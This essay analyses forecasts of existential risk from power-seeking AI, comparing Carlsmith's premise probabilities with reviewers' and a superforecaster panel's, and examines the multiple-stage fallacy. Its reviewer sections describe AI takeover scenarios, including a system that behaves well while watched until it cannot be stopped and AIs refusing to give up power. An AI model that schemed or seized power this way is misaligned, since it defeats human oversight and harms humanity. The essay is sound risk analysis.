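| Multiplied through to | Carlsmith | Reviewers' medians | Panel's final medians | Carlsmith ÷ panel, this premise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
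| Timelines | 65% | 70% | 80% | 0.81 |
| Incentives | 52% | 56% | 72% | 0.89 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 20.8% | 32.2% | 41.8% | 0.69 |
| High-Impact Failures | 13.5% | 20.9% | 10.4% | 2.6 |
| Disempowerment | 5.4% | 10.5% | 0.52% | 8.0 |
| Catastrophe | 5.1% | 8.9% | 0.21% | 2.4 |

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises through the one about a trillion dollars of damage gives similar results for Carlsmith (13.5%) and the panel (10.4%). Carlsmith calculated the panel's last three products himself in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and rounded them to 10%, 0.5% and 0.2%. Taken at face value, the panel's medians imply about a one-in-ten chance that AI systems will seek power against their makers' intentions and do a trillion dollars of damage.

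The two sets of figures diverge at the last two premises. If the damage has been done, Carlsmith's probabilities imply a 38% chance that an existential catastrophe follows (40% × 95%), while the panel's imply a 2% chance (5% × 40%), a 19-fold difference. Together with the small difference in the earlier premises, this makes Carlsmith's full product about 25 times the panel's.

The same 25 can be built up from the six ratios:

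0.81 × 0.89 × 0.69 × 2.6 × 8.0 × 2.4 ≈ 25.

Disempowerment contributes a factor of 8 to the gap between Carlsmith's product and the panel's, about as much as High-Impact Failures (2.6) and Catastrophe (2.4) combined. The factors for the first three premises multiply to about 0.5, which halves the gap. If the panel had given Carlsmith's figures for those three and kept its own for the rest, his product would have been almost 50 times the panel's.

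Swapping figures between the panel and Carlsmith shows how much the product depends on the later premises. Raising only the panel's figure for Disempowerment, from 5% to 40%, would increase its product from 0.2% to 1.7%. Combining the panel's first three figures with Carlsmith's last three gives 10.3%, double his original estimate.

Soares differs from Carlsmith most in the same part of the argument. The last premise of the three-premise version combines High-Impact Failures, Disempowerment and Catastrophe. Carlsmith gave it 20% and Soares 95%, a larger ratio than on either of the other two premises. In the six-premise version, Carlsmith's last three figures multiply to 25% and the panel's to 0.5%. All three parties think it may well be hard to make these systems safe, but their figures for the chance that this leads to catastrophe range from roughly 0.5% to 95%. Soares's figure, unlike the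 other two, does not assume strong incentives, but this slight difference in conditions cannot account for much of the gap.

Part of the gap between Carlsmith and the panel reflects a disagreement about values more than about what will happen. Without the Catastrophe premise, Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to 5.4% and the panel's to 0.52%, about a tenfold difference.

### Alignment optimism is the wrong summary

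Superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the premise about the difficulty of aligning AI, although their lower totals might suggest the opposite. They gave a 58% chance that safe APS systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive, while he gave 40%. Multiplying the probabilities from Timelines through this premise gives a 42% chance that developers will face this problem by 2070 on the superforecasters' figures, and 21% on his.

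The panel's optimism begins with the next premise, High-Impact Failures, which can be false even if alignment is very difficult. For example, developers might do the difficult work anyway, refuse to release a system they do not trust, or release only systems too limited to do much damage. The panel evidently expected at least one of these to happen in most cases. It was more optimistic still about Disempowerment, giving a 95% chance that humans would keep or recover control after a trillion dollars of damage.

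The ratios for Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures are not independent. Suppose one forecaster counts alignment as "much harder" if it doubles the cost of a system, and another only if nobody knows how to do it. Even if they have identical views about the future, the first will give Alignment Difficulty a higher probability and High-Impact Failures a lower one, because the cases that count as difficult now include many that developers could handle by spending more. If the superforecasters used a looser standard than Carlsmith, some of their apparent pessimism about alignment and apparent optimism about deployment would come from how they read "much harder", and would cancel out.

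This is a reason to give more weight to the running product at a trillion dollars of damage, which is closer to an observable event than "much harder" is. The same explanation works less well for Disempowerment, because its condition is a disaster of a stated size and its outcome is the permanent loss of power by nearly everyone. A difference between 40% and 5% there probably reflects a real disagreement about how well societies recover.

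### How far the comparison can bear weight

The 25-fold gap comes from multiplying premise figures, and a product of medians may not match any forecaster's view. When the panel gave a single figure for the whole argument, its median was 1%, only five times lower than Carlsmith's 5%. The method matters even more for the reviewers, who look more worried than Carlsmith if their six medians are multiplied (8.9%) but less worried by their median overall probability (2.75%).

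The superforecasters' near-agreement with Carlsmith on the earlier premises is due in large part to multiplying medians. In the panel's first round, 20 forecasters gave numbers for all the relevant premises. Multiplying each forecaster's own numbers for the premises up to a trillion dollars of damage gives a median of just under 3%, well below the 10.4% from multiplying the final medians. Their median for the remaining step to catastrophe was about 5%. Carlsmith's figures are 13.5% and 38%, so the typical superforecaster's probability was about five times lower for the first part and seven times lower for the second, which is still the larger disagreement.

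The gap between the products was also much smaller in September 2022. The first-round medians multiply to 0.9%, about a sixth of Carlsmith's product, and his figure for Disempowerment was only three times the panel's. The later increase to 8 times may be partly due to the twelve members who joined between the rounds.

### How each group came to be chosen

Open Philanthropy described the superforecasters simply as people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Few, if any, earned that record through their views on AI catastrophe, so they are a useful check on people who began studying the subject because it worried them.

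But selecting forecasters for accuracy on short-term questions may favour people who usually expect things to stay as they are, because over a few months most governments survive and most crises do not become wars. That habit could make them too confident that humanity would recover from an AI disaster in the 2060s, or it could be sound judgment. We cannot tell which from the panel's figures. The panel's members were also probably more interested in AI than most superforecasters, since nearly half of the first 21 considered themselves AI experts.

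The reviewers were selected differently. People who think an AI takeover is absurd have little reason to spend time reviewing a long report about one, so a group of willing reviewers will probably lean towards concern. An organisation that wants useful criticism will also look for critics, which reduces that lean. The mix of views therefore depends on whom Open Philanthropy asked and who agreed. Carlsmith describes himself as "heavily selected" for concern too, since he chose to write the report. He tried to allow for this in his probabilities but admitted that he could do so only hazily.

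With only twelve people, a few invitations can change the median substantially. If two reviewers at 12% or higher had replaced Thorstad and Anonymous 2, the median overall probability would have been 10.5%. If two sceptics at 0.5% or lower had replaced Soares and Kokotajlo, it would have been 1.25%, nearly the same as the panel's. Carlsmith added Lifland's review in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023, which together raised the median from 2% to 2.75%.

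The twelve reviewers come from several fields, and none of them is an expert on everything the argument covers. A computer scientist may know more about Timelines, and a philosopher more about Catastrophe. Their medians therefore don't measure expert opinion the way a survey might. A survey would start from a defined population, such as everyone who published at certain machine-learning conferences, and report how many replied. The disagreement is greatest over how societies would respond to a power-seeking AI system that has done a trillion dollars of damage, which nobody has much experience of.

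A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* noted that people's estimates are also hard to compare because some people are more optimistic than others, and suggested that relative levels of risk are less affected by this than absolute ones. General optimism could explain some of the panel's low figures for the last three premises, but it does not fit the panel's 58% for Alignment Difficulty, which is almost the same as the reviewers' median and well above Carlsmith's figure.

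## The written reasons behind the figures

The twelve reviewers gave written reasons for their probabilities, and Carlsmith answered several of them point by point. These exchanges show which arguments could lead someone to figures like the panel's, but the superforecasters may not have relied on the same arguments. Each panel median combines the judgments of many people, who may have had quite different reasons.

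### Timelines and Incentives

Wallace, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel gave the lowest probabilities for Timelines. Aschenbrenner told Open Philanthropy that he expected other powerful AI to arrive well before APS systems, because long-range planning seemed to him much harder than matching humans at language. This order also made him more optimistic about the later premises, because people would already have years of experience with advanced AI and could use that AI to help control APS systems.

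Soares expected APS systems sooner. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he recalls that fifteen years earlier people thought human-level AI was far off because machines could not recognise images, play Go or write simple programs. Machines then learned to do all three, and by 2021 sceptics could name only vague obstacles. Carlsmith replied that this vagueness may just show how little anyone understands the problem. Engineers understand very fast interstellar spacecraft well enough to list the obstacles, such as fuel and materials, but nobody understands AI well enough to do the same. He also thought it plausible that neuroscientists, after more than 50 years of impressive progress, are less than halfway to emulating a human brain.

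Kokotajlo and Carlsmith debated computing power in the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. They asked how likely the methods of 2020 were to produce APS systems if developers could use a trillion times as much computing power for training. Kokotajlo reasoned that anyone who answers 80% should give at least 40% for a millionfold increase. Otherwise they would be claiming to know that the computing power needed lies near the top of a huge range. Carlsmith roughly accepted this, but he gave only 65% for the trillionfold increase and 25% for the millionfold one. That left him with a 20% chance of APS systems by 2030, against Kokotajlo's 50%. Both expected larger language models to keep improving at predicting text, but they disagreed about whether this would produce APS systems.

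Thorstad, Lifland and Aschenbrenner wanted a clearer account of strategic awareness, the term that led the panel's Expert 10 to give two sets of answers. Garfinkel suggested to Open Philanthropy defining an APS system simply as one that accurately predicts which actions would give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith objected that this would include an "oracle" that can plan how to take power but pursues no objectives of its own. He also wanted to measure capability against the world of 2021, so that a system could count as APS even if everyone's defences had improved enough to contain it.

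Garfinkel also doubted that a single agent would do the most important work. Thousands of people with different skills, using many pieces of software, developed the International Space Station, and he would bet that AI systems would divide up engineering work similarly. Controlling a large collection of programs might be more like running a big institution than understanding one neural network. Keeping humans involved at key points might then work better than against one scheming program. Carlsmith agreed that this would make him more optimistic. Google is an agent in some sense, he wrote, but anyone who treated it as a very large human would predict its behaviour badly. But he warned against concluding that modular systems would be safe, because developers might struggle to understand the parts and to control the whole.

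On Incentives, Garfinkel gave the same 80% as Carlsmith for a somewhat different reason. He argued that planning is never strictly necessary. A version of AlphaGo that could not simulate future moves could in principle match the real one if it played enough games. But learning everything from experience would be so slow that developers would often find planners more efficient. Carlsmith thought some tasks do require planning, such as arriving on a new planet and working out how to build a car from its unfamiliar materials.

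Garfinkel was unsure whether planning would emerge in systems that nobody had designed to plan. He thought the most relevant evidence would be models that perform dramatically better when they have more time to think. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, and later reasoning models improve this way. But their developers trained them to reason at length, so they are not a clean test of whether planning emerges by itself.

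Aschenbrenner also argued that explosive economic growth may require APS systems, because AI that only answers questions might still need people to act on the answers. The incentives to build APS systems would then be extremely large. Anonymous 1, who gave Incentives 50%, thought demand for machine learning might slow down. Few of the panel's members seem to have shared this doubt, since the panel's figure was 90%.

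### Alignment Difficulty

Garfinkel gave this premise 15% and called it his most important disagreement with Carlsmith. He accepts that the great majority of possible goals would favour harmful ways of gaining power, but denies that this is much evidence about the systems developers will actually train. His example is a toy car that can start its engine or leave it off. Starting the engine opens up a vast number of routes, so almost any goal the car might have would favour starting it. But a trainer who wants the engine off only has to penalise the car whenever it starts the engine. Adding many more speeds would make starting the engine useful for even more goals without making the training any harder.

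The toy car has only one forbidden action, but a real system would have to generalise from the bad behaviour its trainers had penalised to kinds they had never seen. For example, a robot that learns to avoid doors marked "EXIT" in green paint might still walk through one marked in red. Garfinkel recognised this problem, but thought that a system whose trainers penalised every form of violence and coercion would have to generalise extraordinarily badly to end up conquering the world. Many clumsy would-be conquerors lie between a helpful assistant and a competent conqueror, and people would notice those. He compared this to a Bond villain who has to learn world domination by trial and error, the way people learn to ride a bike, and who would probably be stopped early on.

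The analogy with human evolution did not worry him much. Violence often helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but trainers would almost never reward an AI system for murder and could regularly reward it for letting people switch it off.

Carlsmith said one of his main sources of optimism is that such training might work. He worries less that trainers will reward visibly bad behaviour than that they will reward good behaviour with a bad motive. Suppose training gives a science AI the goal of learning as much science as it can. If the system understands its situation, it may realise that harming people now would get it corrected, and so behave well until nobody can stop it. Rewarding that good behaviour would reinforce the scheming. Carlsmith admitted that this is "a pretty specific kind of story" and said he would feel much better if he knew it would never happen.

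Garfinkel granted that overseers might miss the clumsy intermediate stages if a system rehearsed them in an internal simulation that nobody could read. So the toy car example shows that we can't tell how hard training will be by counting possible goals, but it is weak evidence about systems that can recognise when someone is testing them.

Thorstad, who gave the premise 0.1%, wanted a fuller positive argument for instrumental convergence, the thesis he disputes in his 2026 paper. Carlsmith has since acknowledged that his discussion of the thesis is one of the weakest parts of his report. But the lack of a good argument for a claim is a reason for uncertainty, and 0.1% is close to certainty that the claim is false. To justify that figure, Thorstad would also need strong reasons to think that safe APS systems will not be much harder to build than dangerous ones.

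Wallace gave the premise 30%. According to Carlsmith's summary, he suspected that learning how to build APS systems is closely connected with understanding their goals, and he doubted that developers would teach AI its goals through anything as crude as training data. Anonymous 1 also thought that further progress in capabilities might require better control over how AI makes decisions. If they are right, developers will gain much of the knowledge needed for safety by learning to build the systems. This may also explain why Wallace gave High-Impact Failures 95%, since that probability is conditional on safe systems being much harder to build, in which case his main reason for optimism has already failed. The success of large language models counts against his view, because developers created them by training on huge amounts of text and still understand little of what happens inside them.

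Soares was far more pessimistic. He expected alignment to take longer than the time between one team building the first sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying such a system, though he did not expect it to be harder than every technical problem humans have solved. He compared saying "maybe it won't be very hard" to a programmer hoping the code will have no bugs. Carlsmith expected researchers to work for years with gradually stronger systems, learning from real failures and using AI tools to help.

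The panel gave this premise 58%, so probably not many of its members were as confident as Garfinkel that training would solve the problem.

### High-Impact Failures and warning shots

Several reviewers based their answers on how people would react to warning shots, accidents that alarm the world but that people can recover from. The size of the accident determines which premise it affects. If an AI system does $10 billion of damage and governments respond with strict controls, they may prevent High-Impact Failures from coming true. An accident that does $1 trillion of damage makes that premise true, and the response to it affects Disempowerment instead. Someone who trusts people to learn from accidents of every size will therefore give both premises low probabilities, as the panel did.

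Anonymous 1 gave High-Impact Failures 10%, expecting warning shots and feedback to prevent them. This reviewer also thought Carlsmith's comparison with climate change was misleading, because far more people and companies can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems. Lifland, who gave 90%, cited the number of developers as a reason for concern. He thought Carlsmith's framing led readers to ask whether a particular system would cause a disaster, when safety requires reaching a state in which nobody deploys a system that could. Carlsmith agreed that his report could have stressed this more.

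Anonymous 1 then gave Disempowerment 90%. The two figures are compatible because, if a trillion dollars of damage happens despite earlier warnings, the usual ways of correcting mistakes have probably failed and there is less reason to rely on them afterwards. The panel's 5% for Disempowerment suggests that its members either did not reason this way or thought a trillion dollars was too small a loss to show that those methods had failed.

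Soares and Aschenbrenner drew opposite lessons from Covid-19. Soares called it a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics and predicted that it would not even end gain-of-function research worldwide, which can make pathogens more dangerous to study them. He argued that only a handful of academics defend that research, whereas enormous business interests will defend AI. Aschenbrenner thought that societies are, if anything, too cautious about new technology. He pointed out that regulators halted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over extremely rare side effects, and that no country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately exposed volunteers to the virus. He thought such trials could have brought a vaccine six months earlier and given the country that ran them a huge advantage.

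Both examples may be accurate, but for different situations. Regulators readily stop a product when they can identify people it harmed, but they find it harder to restrict research whose victims are hypothetical. An AI accident might lead to a recall of the system involved without slowing the development of the next one.

Carlsmith found the gain-of-function example fairly compelling, but he cited Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as counterexamples, much smaller disasters that provoked strong reactions against nuclear power. He wrote that if a rogue AI system crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people with a bioweapon before anyone stopped it, he could readily imagine research bans and even threats to bomb countries that built large computing clusters. Soares expected researchers to make excuses, such as saying the system had made its mistake because it was too stupid.

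There may also be no warning shot. Kokotajlo thought that much of the optimism about AI depends on getting suitable warning shots, and that this could fail to happen in many ways. According to Soares, few systems will be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone, and rapid progress could take developers past that range in a weekend. Aschenbrenner had imagined a frightening accident followed by a worldwide moratorium. Carlsmith responded that the range of AI systems able to cause such an accident but unable to take power might be narrow.

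Even clear evidence of danger might not be enough to stop deployment. Garfinkel said that Carlsmith's explanation of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his views more than anything else in the report. Nanda thought Carlsmith assumed too much that developers weigh costs and benefits rationally, and neglected biases that might make them more reckless than his account implies.

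### Disempowerment

The main reason for a low figure is that people have long managed to restrain powerful agents whose interests conflict with theirs. Aschenbrenner's examples are Amazon and China. He considers them misaligned in different ways, but competitors, governments and rival countries keep them in check. He expects AI to be kept in check too. An APS system would emerge in a world full of other advanced AI, some of which would help people fight it, and it would depend on computer hardware that armed forces could intercept or destroy.

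Carlsmith's main reply was an analogy to chimpanzees. No single human rules the world, and humans hold one another in check, but this has not given chimpanzees any power. Likewise, many misaligned AI systems could compete with one another and still all outcompete humans. For him, the question was therefore whether humans, with the tools they can control, would remain competitive. He thought that without aligned APS systems of their own, any advantages humans had would be a temporary fix at best.

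A panel member who agreed with Aschenbrenner about competition could arrive at 5% instead of Carlsmith's 40%, but Aschenbrenner gave 20%. The 2070 deadline may partly explain the panel's lower probability, because even a temporary fix makes the premise false if it lasts until then.

If the band of capabilities is as narrow as Soares describes, a system capable of a trillion dollars of damage would usually be able to take over completely, which would raise the figure for Disempowerment. Soares gave it 95% in an off-the-cuff estimate using the six-premise version. Carlsmith was sympathetic and considered revising his own figure to connect the two outcomes more closely. This may be partly why his overall estimate later rose above 10%, though he has not said so.

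### Catastrophe

To decide whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, a forecaster has to predict what the AI systems in charge would do and judge how good or bad that would be. For example, AI systems might permanently run the world while billions of digital minds lead happy lives and humans live comfortably without any say in what happens. Two people could agree on every fact about this future and still disagree about whether it had lost most of its potential value, because one might care most about happiness and the other about humans directing their own future.

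Aschenbrenner gave two reasons for his 50%. First, he thought people would fight hardest against AI systems with terrible objectives and would probably stop them, so any systems that took over would tend to be only slightly misaligned. One might maximise real economic output and neglect opera. He thought this would usually be more like a takeover by a political party one dislikes than like a Nazi victory. Second, he saw no reason to assume that AI would have worse values than humans. Evolution is a crude process, yet it produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, and training might do the same.

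Carlsmith disagreed with both. He expects that in most cases where AI disempowers humanity, people will have wanted to prevent it but been unable to. A system that pursued economic output to an extreme would probably break the present connection between output and human welfare. He expects AI systems to pursue things unrelated to what humans care about, such as clicks on a website, rather than to be evil in the way Nazis were. He doubts that training such a system would give it anything like human morality.

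Tarsney, who gave the premise 80%, suggested that humans might have been wrong not to hand power to the AI systems. Garfinkel, at 75%, explained how this could happen. Humans might enslave AI systems, create minds that suffer, or keep the AI population far below what would be morally ideal. If people would never willingly give up power, losing it by accident might be better than keeping it. He also imagined AI systems that, like benign dictators, governed well by our present standards but refused to step down. He suggested that such rulers might be preferable if human values were likely to get worse over time. Carlsmith replied that if humans could still direct large resources as they wished, this would not be the kind of disempowerment he meant.

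The answers to Disempowerment and Catastrophe depend on where each person draws the line between them. Aschenbrenner says he mostly counted only catastrophic takeovers under Disempowerment. If he had included milder ones, he would have given Catastrophe a lower figure. Multiplying the two probabilities removes much of this dependence and gives 10% for Aschenbrenner, 38% for Carlsmith and 2% for the panel.

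Carlsmith declined to adopt the panel's 40% for Catastrophe partly because he thinks the premise is substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics. That is a good reason not to defer to forecasters about what makes a future valuable, but a weaker reason to dismiss their figure altogether, because some of them may have predicted that AI systems would treat humans well. The medians do not separate disagreement about what is valuable from disagreement about what will happen.

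### Reasons and weights

When Carlsmith published the panel's results in October 2023, he said the written arguments he had engaged with so far had not moved him much. The superforecasters' arguments may have been weak, or he may have already taken similar ones into account, since he had been studying the subject for years and had discussed many of the usual objections in his report.

He also suggested that much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give each consideration, more than about which considerations are relevant. The reviews support this. Carlsmith and Garfinkel both thought that developers might succeed in training AI systems not to seek power, but Carlsmith gave Alignment Difficulty 40% and Garfinkel gave it 15%. Aschenbrenner and Soares both treated the response to Covid-19 as evidence about how societies would handle dangerous AI, but drew opposite conclusions from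 it.

A written review can list the right considerations but show little about how well its author weighed them. It may not even support the author's number, as Carlsmith found with Generalist 8's answers of 0.01%. He thought successful forecasters might have their greatest advantage in weighing considerations, although the weighing is harder to argue about than the considerations themselves. If so, their judgment should be most useful on questions such as whether governments would shut down a dangerous AI system in time, and least useful on whether a world run by AI would be worth having.

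## Multiplying the premises against estimating the outcome directly

The panel's final medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but its median answer for the overall probability was 1%. In the first round, the product was the higher figure. The medians multiplied to 0.9%, and the overall median was only 0.3%. The multiple-stage fallacy, which supposedly makes such products too low, might explain the final round, but it would make the first round harder to explain. Most of the first-round gap arises because a product of medians can differ a lot from the products of individual people's estimates.

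### Why a product of medians misleads

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each give probabilities for two premises, the second conditional on the first, and each multiplies correctly.

| | First premise | Second premise | Own product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Ben | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Carla | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 18% |

The two premise medians multiply to 4%, but the median of the three products is 18%. If Carla changes both her answers to 90%, both premise medians become 90% and multiply to 81%, while the median of the three products is still 18%. Nobody has made a mistake in either case. Ana and Ben each doubt a different premise, and the premise medians don't show this.

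Similarly, in September 2022, 14 of the 20 superforecasters who answered every premise with a number gave at least one premise 10% or less, but they doubted different premises. Generalist 2 gave Timelines 5%, Generalist 4 gave Alignment Difficulty 10%, and Generalist 5 gave Disempowerment 4%, and all three ended up well below 1% overall. Yet none of the six medians was below 13.5%. Multiplying the medians therefore gives the answer of a hypothetical forecaster who strongly doubts none of the premises, unlike most of the panel.

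Multiplying each forecaster's own probabilities for the premises avoids the problem. For the 18 forecasters who also gave a single overall probability, the median of these products is 0.2%, close to the 0.25% median of their overall answers, which leaves hardly any of the first-round gap to explain.

The final round can't be checked in the same way without the individual forecasts. The gap there could again come from using medians, since the example shows that their product can be too low as well as too high. It could also reflect a real change in how people answered. Months of discussion may have persuaded some members that their products were too low, or the twelve newcomers may have been more willing to give an overall figure without multiplying. Some people may also have rounded a small probability up to 1%. Whatever the cause, members gave the 1% as their answer, while possibly none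 of them believed the 0.2%.

### How consistent individual members were

For 13 of the 18 first-round forecasters, the overall probability matches the product of their own six figures, apart from small differences that look like rounding. Expert 7's figures, for example, multiply to 0.80%, and this forecaster's overall answer was 0.8%. Such close matches suggest that these forecasters calculated the overall figure by multiplying. If so, the first-round median of 0.3% mostly reflects multiplication rather than direct estimates, so it can't be used to check the probabilities given for the premises.

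The other five are these:

| Forecaster | Product of own six figures | Stated overall probability | Stated ÷ product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% | 700 |
| Expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% | 37 |
| Expert 10 | 0.005% | 0.1% | 21 |
| Generalist 1 | 2.8% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Generalist 6 | 16% | 12% | 0.75 |

Expert 10's mismatch may be an artifact of averaging, because Carlsmith averaged two sets of answers from this person, and the product of the averaged premise probabilities need not equal the averaged overall probability. Generalists 1 and 6 have only small mismatches. But Experts 4 and 9 gave two of the five highest overall probabilities on the panel, even though their premise probabilities imply very little risk.

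One possible explanation is that they forgot to assume the earlier premises when they answered the later ones. Expert 4 gave 7% for High-Impact Failures, 5% for Disempowerment, 6% for Catastrophe and 5% overall. As conditional probabilities, these imply almost no danger. As unconditional probabilities, they are nearly consistent, with a 7% chance that AI ever causes a trillion dollars of damage, a 5% chance that it disempowers humanity, and about the same chance of an existential catastrophe. The probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 34%, so the conditional figures would be about 21% for High-Impact Failures and 71% for Disempowerment.

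Expert 9, who gave 40%, 15% and 10% for the last three premises and 15% overall, fits this reading less well. If the answers are unconditional and disempowerment is always a catastrophe, the overall figure should equal the one for Disempowerment, which it does, but the figure for Catastrophe should also be 15%. This reading of both experts is inferred from the numbers alone. They might equally have made a separate gut estimate of the whole outcome without reconciling the two answers.

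If both experts would have given Catastrophe 95% or more once they assumed the earlier premises, the first-round median for that premise would have been 95%, the same as Carlsmith's figure, instead of 76.5%. Some of the panel's apparent disagreement with him about values may therefore come from confusion about the question.

Generalist 10's overall answer, "20% or around 0%", suggests the same confusion. This forecaster's six figures multiply to 0.0002%, and the figure for Catastrophe was 20%. The 20% may be an answer that assumes humans have already lost power, and the "around 0%" an answer without that assumption. If so, Generalist 10 is among the least worried members of the panel.

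Even when a forecaster's overall probability matches the product of their premises, they may not have conditioned each premise on the earlier ones. Expert 1 gave 0.1% for both Disempowerment and Catastrophe, and an overall probability of 0.000009%, which is close to the product. Taken literally, these answers mean Expert 1 was 99.9% sure that permanently disempowering nearly all humans would not be an existential catastrophe. It seems at least as likely that Expert 1 thought the whole scenario had about a 0.1% chance and gave that number twice. In that case, the overall probability should have been 0.1%, about ten thousand times higher than the one recorded.

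### The three parts of the alleged fallacy

The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump had to pass and assigned 50% to each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put that chance at 74%.

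Yudkowsky blames three mistakes, and the most important is failing to condition each stage's probability on the earlier stages having happened. Silver probably judged the later stages with his original picture of Trump in mind, when he should have imagined what he would believe after watching Trump win for months. Yudkowsky adds that knowing to do this is not enough, because an imagined surprise changes people's minds less than a real one.

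This is the most plausible way for the fallacy to have affected the panel. A member who thinks a trillion dollars of damage is unlikely probably trusts developers to test their systems and governments to react to smaller accidents. To estimate Disempowerment, that member has to imagine that these safeguards have already failed, then judge how well the same institutions would cope with something worse. If the member's earlier trust influences that judgment, the estimate will be too low. With the other final medians unchanged, the median for Disempowerment would have to be 24% instead of 5% for the product to reach the panel's direct estimate of 1%.

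People also avoid extreme figures. The markets' 74% for Trump's last two stages might be about 90% for one and 80% for the other, and Yudkowsky points out that those numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market to back them up. The problem gets worse with more stages, so a motivated sceptic can exploit it by adding them. Someone who thinks six equally likely premises have a 50% chance of all being true must give each of them 89%.

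*Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* applies this to the report. Soares feared that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from the format of the argument. He reasoned that someone trying to look reasonably uncertain will tend to put each step near 50%, so an argument with *n* steps will come out near 1 in 2ⁿ. Six steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and the three steps of Carlsmith's shorter version give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%.

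He also tested himself. His quick answers multiplied to 77% for the three-premise version and 69% for the six-premise version, which is lower by only about a tenth. He took the difference as a sign that he hadn't fully corrected for the effect, even though he was on guard against it.

The tendency to avoid extreme probabilities doesn't explain the panel's low product of 0.2%, which is less than a seventh of Soares's 1 in 64. That tendency lowers a product when the right probabilities are high and people won't go high enough, but it also stops people from going low enough. The panel's 5% for Disempowerment is already far from the middle, and if its members were avoiding extremes, correcting for that would make the figure even lower.

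The remaining mistake Yudkowsky describes is ignoring other routes to the same outcome. It can't explain the panel's gap between 0.2% and 1% either, because the form asked forecasters to count only worlds where all six premises are true when estimating the overall probability. Those routes do matter for the total risk. Soares thinks the premises don't cover some catastrophes, mainly because someone might accidentally deploy a dangerous system, even one that did not look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith doubts that such cases make up close to half of the risk. He says any believable story of AI catastrophe involves a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of humanity along the way. If he is right, adding the missing routes would less than double the estimated risk.

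### Which side gets the long list

Soares has a further complaint that is harder to answer by adjusting a few figures. Carlsmith breaks the catastrophe into several things that must all happen, so survival needs only one of them to fail. Someone could instead list things that must all happen for humanity to survive to 2070, such as having at least 20 more years to prepare, alignment turning out to be pretty easy, and researchers taking the problem seriously and competently. A person trying to be modest might put these at 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival even though none of the three estimates seems pessimistic. These were not Soares's own numbers. He wanted anyone who reasons in stages to try both lists and then reconcile the results.

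Lifland's point about the number of developers raises a similar worry. Some of the later premises may deserve a probability near 100%, but people hesitate to give one that high.

Carlsmith had included positive versions of the argument in his appendix, with premises such as "It won't be possible and financially feasible to build APS AI systems". In the three-premise version, he gives that premise 35%. He gives 65% to alignment not being much harder if such systems are possible, and 80% to no catastrophic disempowerment if alignment is much harder. Together these imply about a 95% chance of avoiding the scenario. The six-premise positive version gives the same answer, because every figure in both is 100% minus the figure in the negative version. Soares objected that catastrophe still required several things all to happen in these versions. Carlsmith agreed that they did not address that problem.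 He had meant them for readers who feel it is careful to give any claim a low probability.

He found Soares's survival list helpful, but thought its force depended on whether survival requires all three things. There is surely some chance of surviving if powerful AI arrives within 20 years, or if a mediocre research community gets an easy version of the problem. This is a fair objection to Soares's list, but it also applies to any list of things that "must" happen, including Carlsmith's, which is why his premises give only a lower bound.

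### In defence of multiplying

If the six conditional probabilities are right, then by the chain rule their product is too. The criticism behind the fallacy is that people are bad at estimating such probabilities. That is a reason not to multiply only if people are better at estimating the whole outcome directly. Carlsmith doubts that they are, because a direct estimate can hide how many things have to go right or wrong, and some outcomes do require many.

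Carlsmith replied to Soares with an example where multiplying is clearly right, a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thinks the skill lies in dividing an argument into its natural parts. If what links all six of Silver's stages is whether Trump is a very effective campaigner, a good forecaster would make that a premise and estimate its probability. Carlsmith suggested that a fast take-off in AI capabilities and general incompetence in how societies respond might link his own premises, but he saw no reason to expect the difficulty of alignment to be closely related to when APS systems arrive. He also thought three premises were too few for anyone to accuse him of padding the argument, and his three-premise version had given much the same overall probability.

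Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy was an estimate of whether cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. Jeff Kaufman, who made the estimate, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016). He said he had made every probability conditional on the earlier ones, and had looked for alternative routes to revival but found none worth counting. He agreed that it is hard to fully imagine having seen several surprising things happen, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. But he argued that two examples were too few to reject the method. Online businesses routinely predict how many visitors will buy something by estimating each step toward a purchase, and he thought this worked much better than guessing the final rate.

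Those businesses can measure each step, though, and nobody has data on how often a trillion dollars of AI damage leads to the end of human control. Forecasters use the method on harder questions too. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* describes breaking questions down as a major part of forecasting, useful when done well. In a comment that readers of Yudkowsky's post singled out, someone who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project remembered the top forecasters multiplying stages all the time. This suggests that the panel's members were used to the exercise, but their practice came from short-term questions with feedback. Few experiments have tested the method, and most concerned quantities such as sales figures rather than chains of yes-or-no premises.

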